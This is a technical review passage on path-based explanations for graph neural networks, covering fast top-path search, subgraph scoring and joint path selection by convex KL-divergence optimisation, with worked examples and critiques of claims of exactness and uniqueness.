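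Xiong and colleagues compared EMP-neu with an exhaustive search on two BA-2motif graphs. Both methods ranked the top 100 paths in the same order, apart from ties, but EMP-neu took 3.4 seconds and the exhaustive search took over three hours. The results also suggest a weakness of ranking itself. In one of the graphs, the top 54 scores all round to 0.1295349, and all 54 paths run among the same five nodes, so selecting the top ten would give ten nearly identical paths.

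### Why summing over neurons blocks the exact method

Users normally want to see nodes rather than neurons. The score of a node-level path is the sum of the scores of all its neuron-level paths, so the node-level path containing the highest-scoring neuron-level path may not have the highest score itself. For example, a node-level path whose neuron-level paths score 5 and −4 has a total score of 1, while one with three neuron-level paths that each score 2 has a total of 6.

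The shortcut also fails because of the sum. Suppose a node V has two neurons, with values of 4 and 1.5. Neighbours A and B each supplied 2 of the first neuron's value, and neighbour C supplied all of the second's. V's messages reach the output through either X or Y. A relevance of 4 comes back to the first neuron through X, and a relevance of 3 comes back to the second through Y.

| Path to the output | Score |
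|---|---|
| A, V, X | 2 |
| B, V, X | 2 |
| C, V, Y | 3 |

The best way to finish a path from V depends on how the path reached V. A path from A should continue through X, and a path from C through Y. A node-level search that stores one choice for V must therefore get some paths wrong. The neuron-level search avoids this by storing a separate choice for each of V's neurons.

AMP-ave, the approximate search for node-level paths, accepts this. For each node U, it chooses the next node V that maximises

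1ᵀ · P_UV · μ_V,

where P_UV is the matrix of fractions for the step from U to V, μ_V is the vector of relevances at V's neurons, and 1ᵀ adds up the result over U's neurons. It keeps P_UV · μ_V for the chosen node as the new vector μ_U. In the example, AMP-ave compares a total of 4 through X with a total of 3 through Y and keeps X. It then returns a path with a score of 2 and misses the one with 3.

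The choice would be correct if the columns of the matrix for the step into V were equal, meaning that each sending neuron contributed the same share to every neuron at V. Each sender would then receive its share of the total relevance at V, so the continuation with the larger total would give more relevance to any sender with a positive share. Xiong and colleagues call this the column-similarity assumption. The "averaging" in the method's name refers to replacing every column with the average column, which justifies the choice. The method still uses the original matrices to pass relevance on, so errors do not build up from layer to layer as long as the choices are right.

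AMP-ave does not take absolute values, because a sum of absolute values over neurons can be very different from the sum of the values themselves. It therefore relies on the sums being mostly positive. On BA-2motif with γ = 0, 4.1% of the sums were negative, 3.7% were positive, and the rest were zero. With γ = 0.2, positive sums outnumbered negative ones by more than two to one.

### How often the approximation finds the right paths

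To measure the error, Xiong and colleagues took ten correctly classified graphs from each of four datasets: BA-2motif, two collections of molecules, and sentences in the form of parse trees. The graphs were small enough for the researchers to score every path and find the true top list. They then checked how many of the paths from AMP-ave were on that list and how much of the list AMP-ave found. The results were generally good when γ was at least 0.2 and poor when γ was 0. They were also good with the setting Schnake and colleagues recommend, in which γ falls from 3 in the first layer to 0 in the last.

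Xiong and colleagues are not much concerned about AMP-ave's failure at γ = 0, because they consider those scores poor explanations. The failure matters more for explaining changes between graphs, because the equivalence that Liu and colleagues proved between their path scores and GNN-LRP holds only for γ = 0. AMP-ave is therefore least reliable for the version of GNN-LRP that belongs to the same family as the scores for altered paths.

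The direct evidence for the column-similarity assumption is weaker than it looks. Xiong and colleagues computed the cosine similarity between each column and the average column, leaving out columns of zeros, and found averages above 0.8 on all four datasets. Cosine similarity compares only the directions of two vectors, but the assumption requires their lengths to match too. If A, B and C in the example have one feature each, every column is a single number and the similarity is 1 for every nonzero column, yet AMP-ave still misses the best path. The comparison with exhaustive search is better evidence, though it covers only small graphs and three-layer models.

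Xiong and colleagues acknowledge that no theorem guarantees AMP-ave's accuracy. They suggest grouping neurons with similar columns so that the assumption holds better within each group. The amount of computation would then grow exponentially with depth again, but with the number of groups as the base.

### A claim of exact search over nodes

He and colleagues present an algorithm that they say finds the best node-level path exactly in comparable time. It treats the task as the standard problem of finding the longest path in a graph without cycles. For each node in the computation graph, it stores one running product of the gradient matrices along a path from that node to the output, without averaging any columns. To compare two ways of continuing the path, it multiplies each product by the node's activations.

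In theory, this avoids some approximation, but "exactly" seems too strong. In the example, V's activations are 4 and 1.5. Suppose the gradients are 1 and 0 through X, and 0 and 2 through Y, which gives the same relevances as before. The algorithm compares 4 × 1 = 4 with 1.5 × 2 = 3, keeps X, and misses the path from C through Y, just as AMP-ave does. V's activations combine the messages from all its neighbours, so they cannot be used to determine which continuation is best for a particular neighbour. The proof mainly counts matrix multiplications and does not rule out this case.

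The two methods compare the same quantity if γ is 0, the network has no biases and the logit is positive. GNN-LRP's relevance at a neuron is then the neuron's activation times its gradient along the chosen continuation, and both methods sum this product over the node's neurons.

He and colleagues also derive a tighter bound on running time for both of the earlier searches. The factor M² counts every pair of nodes, but a program needs to visit only pairs joined by an edge, so M + |E| replaces M². The simulated infection graphs of Xiong and colleagues have 1,000 nodes and about 3,991 edges, so the factor falls from a million to about 5,000.

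### Recovering infection chains

Exhaustive search is impossible on those infection graphs, so Xiong and colleagues tested AMP-ave against known infection histories instead. In each of 100 simulated scenarios, 20 of 1,000 people start out infected. At each of four time steps, every infected person infects each neighbour with a probability of 0.6, and nobody recovers. The researchers recorded the chain of transmission to each person who caught the infection. They trained a four-layer GNN on 80 scenarios to predict who would be infected at the end, and tested it on the other 20. It was right 82.5% of the time, close to the 83.1% reached by an oracle that knew the simulation's parameters and ran it 1,000 times.

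The top five paths for a person included the recorded chain with a recall of 94.22%, close to that of the oracle, which ranked chains by how often they occurred in its simulations. Two baselines did clearly worse. They joined the 25 edges with the highest Integrated Gradients scores into paths and scored each path by either the sum or the product of its edge scores. These baselines were improvised for this test because no other method that ran in reasonable time produced paths.

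The 94% is less striking if most people have only a few possible chains. With about four incoming contacts per person, an average person can be reached by roughly 340 routes of up to four contacts, and about seven of these start at an initial carrier. A method that favours routes from carriers would often include the right one in its top five. The test also measures the model, the scores and the search together, so it cannot show whether AMP-ave found the highest-scoring paths. It also relies on the assumption that the model predicts infections by following chains.

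He and colleagues ran a similar test with a stricter target. Their four-layer model predicted how many steps separate a person from the nearest infected one, and it was right for everyone in the test graph. They explained only people with a single shortest chain and counted a success when the top-ranked path matched that chain. Their algorithm recovered 99.07% of the chains and AMP-ave 91.12%, each in about eight seconds on average. They used gradients, which correspond to γ = 0, where AMP-ave had already done badly. Since the two selection rules coincide in the simplest case at this setting, the gap may come from biases or implementation details. The result supports their program as a practical way to find one path on this task, but it comes from a single test graph and does not show that the search is exact.

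### What the search costs in practice

Xiong and colleagues measured running times on a laptop processor. Integrated Gradients and GNNExplainer appear for comparison, although they score edges and not paths.

| Method | BA-2motif, seconds | Infection, seconds |
|---|---|---|
| AMP-ave, best path | 0.003 | 0.137 |
| AMP-ave, top 25 paths | 0.123 | 1.217 |
| AMP-ave, top 1,000 paths | 2.574 | 86.006 |
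| Integrated Gradients on edges | 0.124 | 0.514 |
| GNNExplainer | 0.371 | 60.621 |
| Exhaustive GNN-LRP | 15.879 | more than 10¹¹ (estimate) |

For a budget that a person could read, the search is about as fast as the common edge-based methods.

EMP-neu, the exact search, also needs much more memory than AMP-ave. It has to store the fractions for every pair of neurons in neighbouring layers, which is about a billion numbers for one layer of the infection model, with 32 neurons per node. AMP-ave can compute what it needs from the edge weights, the activations and the model's weights, which total about a million numbers. EMP-neu is therefore hard to run on large graphs, even though its number of steps is manageable.

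### Which scores the searches can handle

Both searches need scores that are products of one matrix per layer. Xiong and colleagues note that this may exclude some kinds of GNN until someone develops suitable propagation rules for them. The method isn't specific to graphs, though, and they point out that it would work for any feed-forward network. As He and colleagues show, it also extends to GOAt, a 2024 method that expands a GNN's output into a large sum of products, because each product is the score of a neuron-level path.

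The contributions that Liu and colleagues compute for altered paths with DeepLIFT are also products, but the multiplier at a neuron depends on whether the path crosses an altered edge between that neuron and the output. A search that works backwards from the output can determine this at every step, but it would need to store two values for each neuron, one for paths that have already crossed an altered edge and one for paths that have not. At the input, it would keep only the paths that have crossed one. This would roughly double the storage without making the search exponential again. At the node level, the sum over neurons would cause the same problem as before.

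### Adding up all the paths in a subgraph

A year before their search for single paths, Xiong and colleagues solved the related problem of scoring a whole subgraph. Schnake and colleagues had defined the score of a set of nodes S as the sum of the scores of all paths that stay within S. Computing this sum one path at a time takes a number of steps that grows exponentially with the network's depth.

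The faster method works backwards from the output and adds where the max-product algorithm takes a maximum:

r_U^(t−1) = Σ_{V in S} P_UV^(t) · r_V^(t).

Here r_U is the vector of relevances that reach U along all paths inside S. In the three-node example with features 1, 2 and 3, let S contain J and K. In layer 1, a relevance of 3 reaches J and a relevance of 6 reaches K. At the input, J receives 1/3 × 3 + 1/6 × 6 = 2, and K receives 2/3 × 3 + 1/3 × 6 = 4. The total of 6 equals the sum of the scores of the four paths inside S.

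This is the sum-product algorithm, and it is exact at the node level. It works with negative factors because multiplication distributes over addition whatever the signs, and it can sum over neurons because the order of two sums does not matter. Finding the best path is harder because it requires a maximum outside a sum, and the order of a maximum and a sum cannot be swapped.

On five-node subgraphs in BA-2motif, Xiong and colleagues cut computation time from 224 to 4 milliseconds for a three-layer model, and from 142 seconds to 10 milliseconds for a seven-layer one.

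Unlike path search, however, the method scores a set S that the user has to supply, and it returns one total that does not show which paths produced it. With the features −1, 3 and −1 from the second version of the example, the score of J and K together is 4. This is the sum of two paths with scores of 3 and two with scores of −1, but a user who sees only the total would not know that some of the paths lowered the output.

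The definition also excludes any path with a node outside S. In the version with features 1, 2 and 3, the highest-scoring path, (L,K,J), adds nothing to the score of J and K, although two of its three nodes are in the set. Xiong and colleagues therefore propose a discount α between 0 and 1. They multiply the score of each path that touches S by α for every node outside S, so a path that stays inside counts in full. With α = 1/2, the path (L,K,J) adds 1.5 and the total rises from 6 to 7.5. Setting α = 0 gives the original definition.

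They tested the discount by adding or removing a graph's nodes in an order set by the subgraph scores. On BA-2motif, values of α near 0 worked best, which makes sense because the nodes outside the house or circle are random. On molecules and sentences, a larger α sometimes improved the order. With the best α for each method, their scores beat three simpler attribution methods in six of eight comparisons. They had no procedure for choosing α in advance, so users who can't tune it on such a test may not get the same advantage.

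## Why the highest-scoring paths can make a poor set

A fast search for the top-ranked paths helps only if those paths explain the prediction well as a set. In the second version of the three-node example, with the features −1, 3 and −1, J's output rises by 3 and the altered paths contribute 3, 2, −1 and −1. With a budget of one path, top-ranked selection keeps (K,K,J), whose contribution equals the rise. With a budget of two, it adds (K,J,J), and the total becomes 5, which is 2 too high. Pairing (K,K,J) with either path that contributes −1 gives 2, which is only 1 too low.

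Liu and colleagues therefore argue that paths should be selected jointly. If the aim is to reproduce the prediction on G1, how close a set comes depends on its total, so the benefit of adding a path depends on which paths are already in the set. Scores computed separately for each path don't account for this.

### When ranking is enough

Ranking finds the best set of n paths whenever a set's value is the sum of values assigned to each path separately, because replacing a path in the set with a higher-valued one outside it always increases the total. Ranking by signed score therefore finds the n paths that together raised a logit the most.

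Ranking can also be optimal when the aim is to match a target. With two classes, the softmax probabilities depend only on the difference between the two logits. If every path moves this difference in the same direction, no selection can overshoot the target, so the n largest contributions come closest to it. The papers do not state this condition, but it follows from the softmax formula. The first version of the three-node example is similar. It has a single output and contributions of 1, 2, 2 and 3, so the best pair is (L,K,J) and either of the two paths that contribute 2.

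Joint selection is therefore justified only if the user wants to match a target and either the contributions have mixed signs or there are more than two classes.

### Contributions that cancel

Liu and colleagues illustrate cancellation with a logit that changes by 2. An attribution method splits this change among three edges as 10 − 9 + 1. The arithmetic is the same for paths. Suppose the explanation may contain at most two paths.

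| Selected contributions | Total | Distance from 2 | Size |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| 10 and −9 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 10 | 10 | 8 | 1 |
| 10 and 1 | 11 | 9 | 2 |

Liu and colleagues prefer the 1 alone as the simplest and most accurate choice. It is the simplest, but it is only as accurate as 10 and −9, the pair selected by absolute score. With a budget of two, ranking by signed score therefore gives a less accurate set than the 1 alone, while ranking by absolute score gives an equally accurate but larger one. With a budget of one, both rankings select the 10 and miss by 8. The example allows the 1 alone because its budget is "at most two" paths. The optimisation problem that they go on to solve requires exactly n paths, so it could return the 1 alone only if the user set n to one.

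Slides by Liu and Xie give a simpler example, in which four paths have scores of 5, −5, 2 and 2, for a total of 4. With a budget of two paths, ranking by absolute score picks 5 and −5, which cancel out and explain no more than an empty set. Ranking by signed score picks 5 and 2, which overshoot the total by 3. The two paths that score 2 match the total exactly.

A set of paths chosen to match the total change may hide the strongest influences. If one path in a fraud detector pushes the logit up by 10 and another pushes it down by 9, a user would probably want to know about both. An explanation that contains only a third path, which raises the logit by 1, leaves out both. Joint selection finds a few paths that together reproduce the change, whereas absolute ranking finds the paths with the largest individual effects.

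Some methods keep the ranking but control the mix of signs. Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025), in *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, searched language models for circuits, small parts of the computation graph that reproduce the model's behaviour on a task. They reserved a fixed share of the budget for the edges with the highest positive scores and filled the rest by absolute score. On a task where GPT-2 must identify which person in a sentence receives something, this cut the gap between circuit and model from 0.0411 to 0.0221. But it narrowed the gap in only three of six pairs of model and task, and the best share varied from pair to pair.

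### Shifts that softmax ignores

AxiomPath-Topk, the simplest selection rule that Liu and colleagues test, adds up each path's contributions over all classes, Σ_j C_{p,j}, and keeps the n paths with the highest sums. A path that adds (3, 3, 3) to the logits of three classes has a sum of 9, so it outranks a path that adds (2, 0, −1), which has a sum of 1.

Suppose the logits on G0 are (1, 2, 3). The first path raises all three equally, to (4, 5, 6), which leaves every probability unchanged. The second path changes them to (3, 2, 2). This raises the probability of the first class from 0.09 to 0.58 and changes the prediction from the third class to the first.

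The weakness goes beyond this example. We can split any path's contribution to the logits into its average over the classes, which shifts all logits equally, and the deviations from that average, which sum to zero. Softmax probabilities depend only on the deviations. The AxiomPath-Topk score is the average multiplied by the number of classes, so it measures only the part that doesn't affect the probabilities. For example, a path that adds (5, 0, −5) to the logits scores zero even though it changes the probabilities.

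Training does little to make these sums meaningful. Under the usual cross-entropy loss, the gradients with respect to a node's logits sum to zero over the classes. Plain gradient descent therefore leaves the sums of the last layer's weights over the classes at their random starting values, although other optimisers can change these sums.

This problem comes from the score, so a better score can fix it without joint selection. For example, the DeepLIFT baseline of Liu and colleagues ranks paths by their contribution to the newly predicted class minus their contribution to the old one. The subtraction cancels shifts common to both classes, but it ignores any other classes. When the predicted class stays the same and only its probability changes, the baseline in their later paper uses the contribution to that class alone, and the problem returns. The problem does not arise in a model that computes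 one logit and turns it into a probability with a sigmoid function.

The fault also weakens one piece of evidence for joint selection. Liu and colleagues found that AxiomPath-Topk did worse than another variant, AxiomPath-Linear, and concluded that paths must be selected jointly. AxiomPath-Linear drops the logarithmic term from the KL divergence and maximises

Σ_p x_p · Σ_j Pr_j(G1) · C_{p,j},

where each x_p lies between 0 and 1 and the x_p add up to n. The best solution sets x_p to 1 for the n paths with the largest inner sums and to 0 for the rest. AxiomPath-Linear is therefore also a ranking, with each class weighted by its new probability, and the comparison is between two ways of scoring paths separately.

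### Paths that do the same work

Paths can also be redundant. Suppose one of two classes starts with a probability of 0.5, and three paths each raise its logit by 3. The first path raises the probability to 0.953, the second to 0.998 and the third to 0.9999. Ranking gives all three the same score, although the third barely changes the probability. With two classes, this only makes the explanation longer than necessary, since all three paths shift the prediction in the same direction.

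With three classes, redundancy among paths can ruin the selection. Suppose the logits on G0 are (0, 3, 3) and there are four altered paths. Two of the paths add (0, 0, −6) each, and the other two add (0, −6, 0) each. Together, the four paths raise the probability of the first class from 0.02 to 0.9998.

| Two selected paths | Resulting logits | Probability of the first class |
|---|---|---|
| Both lower the third class | (0, 3, −9) | 0.05 |
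| Both lower the second class | (0, −9, 3) | 0.05 |
| One lowers each | (0, −3, −3) | 0.91 |

After one path has lowered the third class, the second class has a probability of 0.95, and another path of the same kind barely changes this. No score based on a path's own contribution solves this problem, because two identical paths must receive the same score. The top two paths are therefore always of the same kind, unless all four tie and the choice is random.

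A score that takes other paths into account can still have this problem. Gui and colleagues start from a weighted average of how much a path changes the prediction when it joins different sets of other paths, as in a Shapley value, but interchangeable paths still receive equal scores. *FSX* (2026) perturbs the messages on layer edges and keeps the K layer edges whose perturbation changes the prediction most. If two layer edges can each support the prediction without the other, perturbing either one alone may have little effect, so both may rank low.

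Liu and colleagues found that a few selected paths often explained a change in prediction poorly when the predicted probability of one class was close to 1 for either graph. Their method selects paths jointly, so joint selection does not remove this difficulty. If a class leads by a wide margin and each path reduces the margin only slightly, no small set of paths can explain the change well.

### Trying every set

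The surest way to find the best set of paths is to compute the divergence for every set. We can do this for the example from Liu and Xie in which five altered paths change the logits from (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 1), a divergence of 1.15. The contributions below are theirs, and we calculated the divergences.

| Path | Contribution to each class | Sum over classes | Divergence with this path alone |
|---|---|---|---|
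| (J,I,J) | 2, 0, 2 | 4 | 1.40 |
| (J,K,J) | 1, 0, 0.5 | 1.5 | 0.90 |
| (L,K,J) | −1, 0, −1.5 | −2.5 | 1.10 |
| (J,L,J) | −0.1, 0.5, −2 | −1.6 | 0.72 |
| (K,L,J) | 0.1, −0.5, −1 | −1.4 | 0.59 |

Of the ten possible pairs, the best is (J,I,J) with (J,L,J), which leaves a divergence of 0.28. On its own, (J,I,J) is the worst of the five paths, because it raises the third class, which is already too high, as much as it raises the first. Once (J,L,J) has lowered the third class by 2, this increase does little harm. AxiomPath-Topk selects (J,I,J) and (J,K,J) and leaves a divergence of 1.25, more than selecting no paths. Ranking by the new class minus the old one selects (J,L,J) and (K,L,J) and leaves 0.42. Even the best pair does not reproduce the new prediction, since the third class stays slightly ahead of the first.

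There are 75,287,520 ways to choose 5 paths from 100. A computer that checks a million sets per second could try them all in about 75 seconds. In their node-classification experiments, Liu and colleagues select one to five paths when a target has between 10 and 100 altered paths, so an exhaustive search could have measured how close each method came to the optimum, but they do not include one among their baselines. For targets with more than 1,000 altered paths, they select 15 to 19, which makes trying every set infeasible. *On Explainability of Graph Neural Networks via Subgraph Explorations* (2021) also rejects enumerating the subgraphs of large, complex graphs as intractable.

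No algorithm is likely to solve every case of path selection quickly. With two classes, only a path's effect on the difference between the logits matters. A set reproduces the new prediction exactly if the effects of the omitted paths add up to zero. Deciding whether some numbers in a list add up to zero is a form of the subset-sum problem, which is NP-complete, so no known algorithm solves all large cases efficiently. We derived the connection to path selection ourselves, and it concerns the worst case.

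Many two-class problems may be manageable in practice. A program can round the contributions to a grid and record which totals it can reach with one path, two paths and so on. With 1,000 paths, a budget of 20 and 10,000 grid values, this takes about 200 million steps. But each additional class adds a dimension to the grid, so the method soon becomes impractical.

### Building the set greedily

Greedy forward selection starts with an empty set and repeatedly adds the path that reduces the divergence most. Choosing 5 of 100 paths takes only 490 evaluations. In the example with 10, −9 and 1, the procedure selects the 1 first. If it is allowed to stop early, it stops there, because adding either of the others would increase the error.

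Greedy selection can also make an early choice that it cannot undo. With scores of 5, −5, 2 and 2 and a target of 4, it takes the 5 first because 5 is closer to 4 than 2 is. No second choice then gives an exact match, although 2 and 2 would. Among the five paths of Liu and Xie, it begins with (K,L,J), adds (J,K,J) and ends with a divergence of 0.39, while the best pair has 0.28. Swapping paths afterwards fixes this case. Replacing (K,L,J) with (J,L,J) lowers the divergence to 0.31, and replacing (J,K,J) with (J,I,J) then gives the best pair. Swapping can still get stuck in other cases.

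A standard guarantee for greedy selection does not apply here. George Nemhauser, Laurence Wolsey and Marshall Fisher proved in 1978 that greedy selection achieves at least 63% of the best possible value if adding an item never lowers the value and if an item helps less as the set grows. Path selection violates both conditions. Adding (J,I,J) to the empty set raises the divergence by 0.25, but adding it after (J,L,J) lowers the divergence by 0.44.

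Researchers have applied greedy methods to GNNs, but to select something other than computation paths or for a different purpose. *Greedy PIG* (2023) selects edges of the input graph in rounds, recomputing Integrated Gradients after each round, to preserve a three-layer GCN's prediction. *Towards Fine-Grained Explainability for Heterogeneous Graph Neural Network* (2023) searches greedily for influential paths in graphs with several types of nodes, such as authors, papers and conferences. The search is much faster than earlier explainers that rely on sampling, but running times do not measure how well the paths work as a set.

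*Have Faith in Faithfulness* (2024) reports that, in language models, greedy search produces more faithful circuits than taking the top n edges by absolute score. The search works backwards from the output, adding high-scoring edges that feed the parts already selected, and does not update the scores as the circuit grows. Its advantage probably comes from keeping the circuit connected, because an edge with no route to the output cannot affect it. A computation path already runs from the input to the output, so selecting paths greedily would not bring the same advantage.

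### Integer programming

An integer programme gives each path a variable x_p that is 1 if the path is selected and 0 if not, and minimises the divergence while requiring the variables to add up to n. A solver typically uses branch and bound. It first allows fractions, which gives a lower limit on the divergence, and then splits the problem by fixing one variable to 0 in one branch and to 1 in the other. It discards a branch whose lower limit is no better than the best set found so far. If the solver finishes, the set is optimal. If it stops early, the lower limit still shows how much better any other set could be, which greedy selection cannot provide. In the worst case, the number of branches grows exponentially.

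Liu and Xie formulate a problem of this kind for layer edges, with exactly n variables equal to 1. They solve it with cvxpy, a general optimisation library, and state that the running time grows with the cube of the number of changed layer edges. No known method solves every such problem exactly that fast, which suggests that they solve a relaxed version or approximate the solution.

Nikankin and colleagues tested an integer programme against greedy search on language-model circuits. The integer programme was much better at maximising the total score of the selected edges, but its circuits were not much more faithful to the model. Used alone, it made the circuit match the model more closely in three of six validation comparisons and less closely in the other three. It also scaled poorly with the number of edges. The researchers suspect that the scores don't reflect the edges' true importance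 closely enough for exact optimisation to help.

That concern applies to paths too, since a path's contribution can differ from its effect in the model. However, the experiment is a weak test of joint selection. Its objective is a sum of separate scores, and only the rules that keep the circuit connected make the problem harder than ranking. Paths need no such rules, so the same programme would return the top-ranked paths.

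None of these studies uses greedy selection or an exact integer programme to choose GNN computation paths with the divergence as the objective. Liu and colleagues instead allow each x_p to be a fraction. This makes the problem convex and much easier to solve, but they must then convert the fractions back into a set of paths.

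## Selecting paths jointly by convex optimisation

AxiomPath-Convex, the selection method of Liu and colleagues, gives each path p a weight x_p between 0 and 1, so a path can be partly included during the search. The weights must add up to the budget n. A solver finds the weights that bring the prediction as close as possible to the one on G1, and the n paths with the largest weights become the explanation.

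### Deriving the objective

The weights define a prediction partway between G0 and G1. Its logits are

z_j(x) = z_j(G0) + Σ_p x_p · C_{p,j},

where C_{p,j} is the contribution of path p to class j. If every weight is 0, these are the logits on G0. If every weight is 1, completeness makes them equal to the logits on G1.

Let Pr(x) be the softmax of these logits. The aim is to minimise

KL(Pr(G1) ‖ Pr(x)) = Σ_j Pr_j(G1) · [ln Pr_j(G1) − ln Pr_j(x)].

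The logarithm of a softmax probability is the logit minus ln Z, where Z is the sum of the exponentials of all the logits. Substituting this for both distributions gives

KL = Σ_j Pr_j(G1) · [z_j(G1) − z_j(x)] − ln Z(G1) + ln Z(x).

By completeness, the difference in square brackets is the part of the contributions that the weights leave out:

KL = Σ_j Pr_j(G1) · Σ_p (1 − x_p) · C_{p,j} − ln Z(G1) + ln Z(x).

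We can check this on the example from Liu and Xie, in which five altered paths change the logits from (1, 2, 3) to (3, 2, 1). The best pair of paths contributes (1.9, 0.5, 0), leaving out (0.1, −0.5, −2). Weighting these omitted contributions by the new probabilities gives −0.24. With this pair, ln Z is 3.92, compared with 3.41 on G1, a difference of 0.51. Before rounding, the two terms sum to 0.28, which matches the divergence we found for this pair by trying every set.

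Terms that contain no weights have no effect on which weights are best. Without them, the problem is to minimise

F(x) = −Σ_p x_p · Σ_j Pr_j(G1) · C_{p,j} + ln Σ_j exp(z_j(G0) + Σ_p x_p · C_{p,j}),

subject to 0 ≤ x_p ≤ 1 for every path and Σ_p x_p = n. The first term rewards paths that raise the classes that are likely on G1. The second penalises raising any logit, and most strongly the logits of the classes that the current weights already make likely.

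### Why the problem is convex

A function is convex if the straight line between any two points on its graph never runs below the graph. Every local minimum of a convex function is also a global minimum, so a solver that keeps moving downhill cannot get stuck at a bad solution.

The first term of F is linear in the weights and therefore convex. The second term is a log-sum-exp function, the logarithm of a sum of exponentials. This function is convex, and it remains convex in the weights because its inputs are linear in them. The permitted weights also form a convex set, because averaging two weight vectors that each add up to n gives another that adds up to n. Liu and colleagues solve the problem with SCS, a general-purpose solver, through the cvxpy library.

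The order of the two distributions matters because the swapped divergence, KL(Pr(x) ‖ Pr(G1)), is not convex in the logits, and we would lose the guarantee that every local minimum is global. This divergence never exceeds −ln of the smallest probability in Pr(G1), however far we move the logits. A convex function bounded above along an entire line must be constant on that line, but the swapped divergence varies with the logits.

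### From weights back to paths

For the five paths of Liu and Xie and a budget of two, we solved the problem by hand.

| Path | Contribution to each class | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| (J,I,J) | 2, 0, 2 | 0.37 |
| (J,K,J) | 1, 0, 0.5 | 0 |
| (L,K,J) | −1, 0, −1.5 | 0 |
| (J,L,J) | −0.1, 0.5, −2 | 0.63 |
| (K,L,J) | 0.1, −0.5, −1 | 1 |

With these weights, the divergence falls from 1.15 to 0.21. AxiomPath-Convex selects the two paths with the largest weights, (K,L,J) and (J,L,J), which together leave a divergence of 0.42. Greedy selection does better, leaving 0.39, and the best pair, (J,I,J) and (J,L,J), leaves 0.28. The best pair omits (K,L,J), the only path with a weight of 1.

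The fractional solution uses 0.37 of (J,I,J) to raise the first class, but rounding removes this path. Keeping (J,I,J) at full strength alongside (K,L,J) would not work either. That pair leaves 0.78, because (J,I,J) raises the third class by 2 and (K,L,J) lowers it by only 1. Replacing (K,L,J) with (J,I,J) after rounding gives the best pair, so such swaps are worth trying before accepting the rounded set.

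The objective scales each path's contribution by its weight and computes the divergence once, so the weights are not quite the selection probabilities that Liu and colleagues describe. If we always kept (K,L,J) and then drew (J,L,J) with probability 0.63 or (J,I,J) with probability 0.37, the average divergence would be 0.55, far above 0.21. Because the divergence is convex in the logits, averaging it over such draws cannot give a lower value than averaging the contributions first.

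The fractional solution still gives a lower bound on the divergence that any set of n paths can leave, because each such set is also a permitted choice of weights. In the example, this bound is 0.21, so a user who finds a pair that leaves 0.28 knows, without checking the other pairs, that none can improve on it by more than 0.07.

Joshi and Boyd (2009), in *Sensor Selection via Convex Optimization*, use the same approach to choose a few sensors out of many so as to estimate unknown quantities accurately. They call their method a heuristic. It returns a set of sensors and a bound on the performance of any set, but does not guarantee that the chosen set performs close to the bound. "Heuristic" also describes AxiomPath-Convex better than the claim of Liu and colleagues that it selects paths "optimally", because the selected paths may not be optimal even though the weights are.

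### Links, whole graphs and events

The derivation requires only that the logits be linear in the path contributions, so it extends to other tasks. To predict whether nodes I and J are linked, Liu and colleagues concatenate the two nodes' output vectors and take the dot product with a weight vector θ, which gives a single logit. A path that ends at I changes this logit by the dot product of its contribution to I's vector and the half of θ that multiplies that vector, and likewise for J. A sigmoid turns the logit into a probability, which is equivalent to a softmax over two classes with one logit fixed at zero. A single limit on the number of paths covers both nodes, so the user does not have to decide how many to select for each.

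For a prediction about a whole graph, the model averages the vectors of all nodes and applies a final linear layer. We therefore multiply each path's contribution by that layer's weights and divide it by the number of nodes. In MUTAG, a collection of molecules with about 18 atoms on average, a path has about 1/18 of the effect it would have if the prediction concerned only the atom where the path ends. We select paths into all nodes under a single shared budget.

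Joint selection can also be applied to elements other than paths. Liu, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Towards the Explainability of Temporal Graph Networks*, explain models that keep a memory vector for each node and update it after every event, such as a message between two users. They use layer-wise relevance propagation to divide the logits among past events. The contributions again add up to the logits, so they can derive a KL objective and use it to choose events. They give the same reason for not taking the top-ranked events: probabilities depend nonlinearly on logits. Their method outperformed four baselines, but it also traces how past events shaped each node's memory, which earlier explainers did not do. The comparison therefore does not show how much the selection step contributed.

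### Is there only one best solution?

Liu and colleagues state that the problem is convex "and has a unique optimal solution". Convexity does not imply uniqueness, because a convex function can reach its minimum at more than one point. The counterexamples below are ours.

The objective depends on the weights only through the logits, so two sets of weights that produce the same logits give the same value. Suppose a model has two classes, the difference between their logits is 0 on G0 and 2 on G1, and three paths change this difference by 10, −9 and 1. With a budget of one path, both rows of this table match the new prediction exactly.

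| Weights on 10, −9 and 1 | Weighted total | Path selected | Divergence after rounding |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1/9, 0, 8/9 | 10/9 + 8/9 = 2 | 1 | 0.07 |
| 11/19, 8/19, 0 | 110/19 − 72/19 = 2 | 10 | 0.83 |

Every mixture of the two rows is also optimal, so there are infinitely many solutions, and the explanation depends on which one the solver returns. One row comes close to the new prediction, but the other leaves a larger divergence than the 0.33 left by selecting no paths.

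A small penalty on the squares of the weights would make the solution unique, but not necessarily better. In this example, the optimal weights with the smallest sum of squares are about 0.40, 0.26 and 0.34. The largest belongs to the 10, so the penalty would consistently select the worse path.

Ties can also undo the main advantage of joint selection, which is avoiding redundant paths. In the earlier three-class example, two paths lower the second class, two lower the third, and the best pair contains one of each kind. The optimal weights must add up to 1 within each kind, but any split is optimal, including (1, 0) and (1/2, 1/2). If the solver treats identical paths alike, all four weights are 1/2, and rounding may then pick two paths of the same kind.

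The optimal distribution is unique, even though the optimal weights may not be. Adding the same constant to every logit doesn't change the distribution. It also leaves F unchanged, because it lowers the first term by as much as it raises the second. F is strictly convex in every other direction. If two optimal sets of weights gave different distributions, their average would therefore have a lower F than either, so they could not have been optimal.

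Liu and colleagues' comparison with multi-class logistic regression does not support uniqueness either. They liken the weights to regression coefficients and the paths to features. In this analogy, the model has one coefficient per path and fits them all to a single training example, whose label is the distribution on G1. Regression with more features than data commonly has many solutions. *On the existence of the maximum likelihood estimate and convergence rate* (2020) shows that even in ordinary multi-class logistic regression, adding the same constant to certain coefficients does not change the loss.

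*Log-sum-exp neural networks and posynomial models for convex and log-log-convex data* (2018) gives a condition under which a log-sum-exp function is strictly convex, which would rule out ties. To apply it here, we put the contributions to each class in a vector with one entry per path. The differences between these vectors must point in enough independent directions to cover every possible change in the weights. With c classes, there are at most c − 1 independent differences. Changes in m weights that keep their sum fixed have m − 1 independent directions, so the condition requires at least as many classes as paths. The 2022 experiments used target nodes with more than 10 altered paths and datasets with 3 to 15 classes, so the condition would have failed for most targets.

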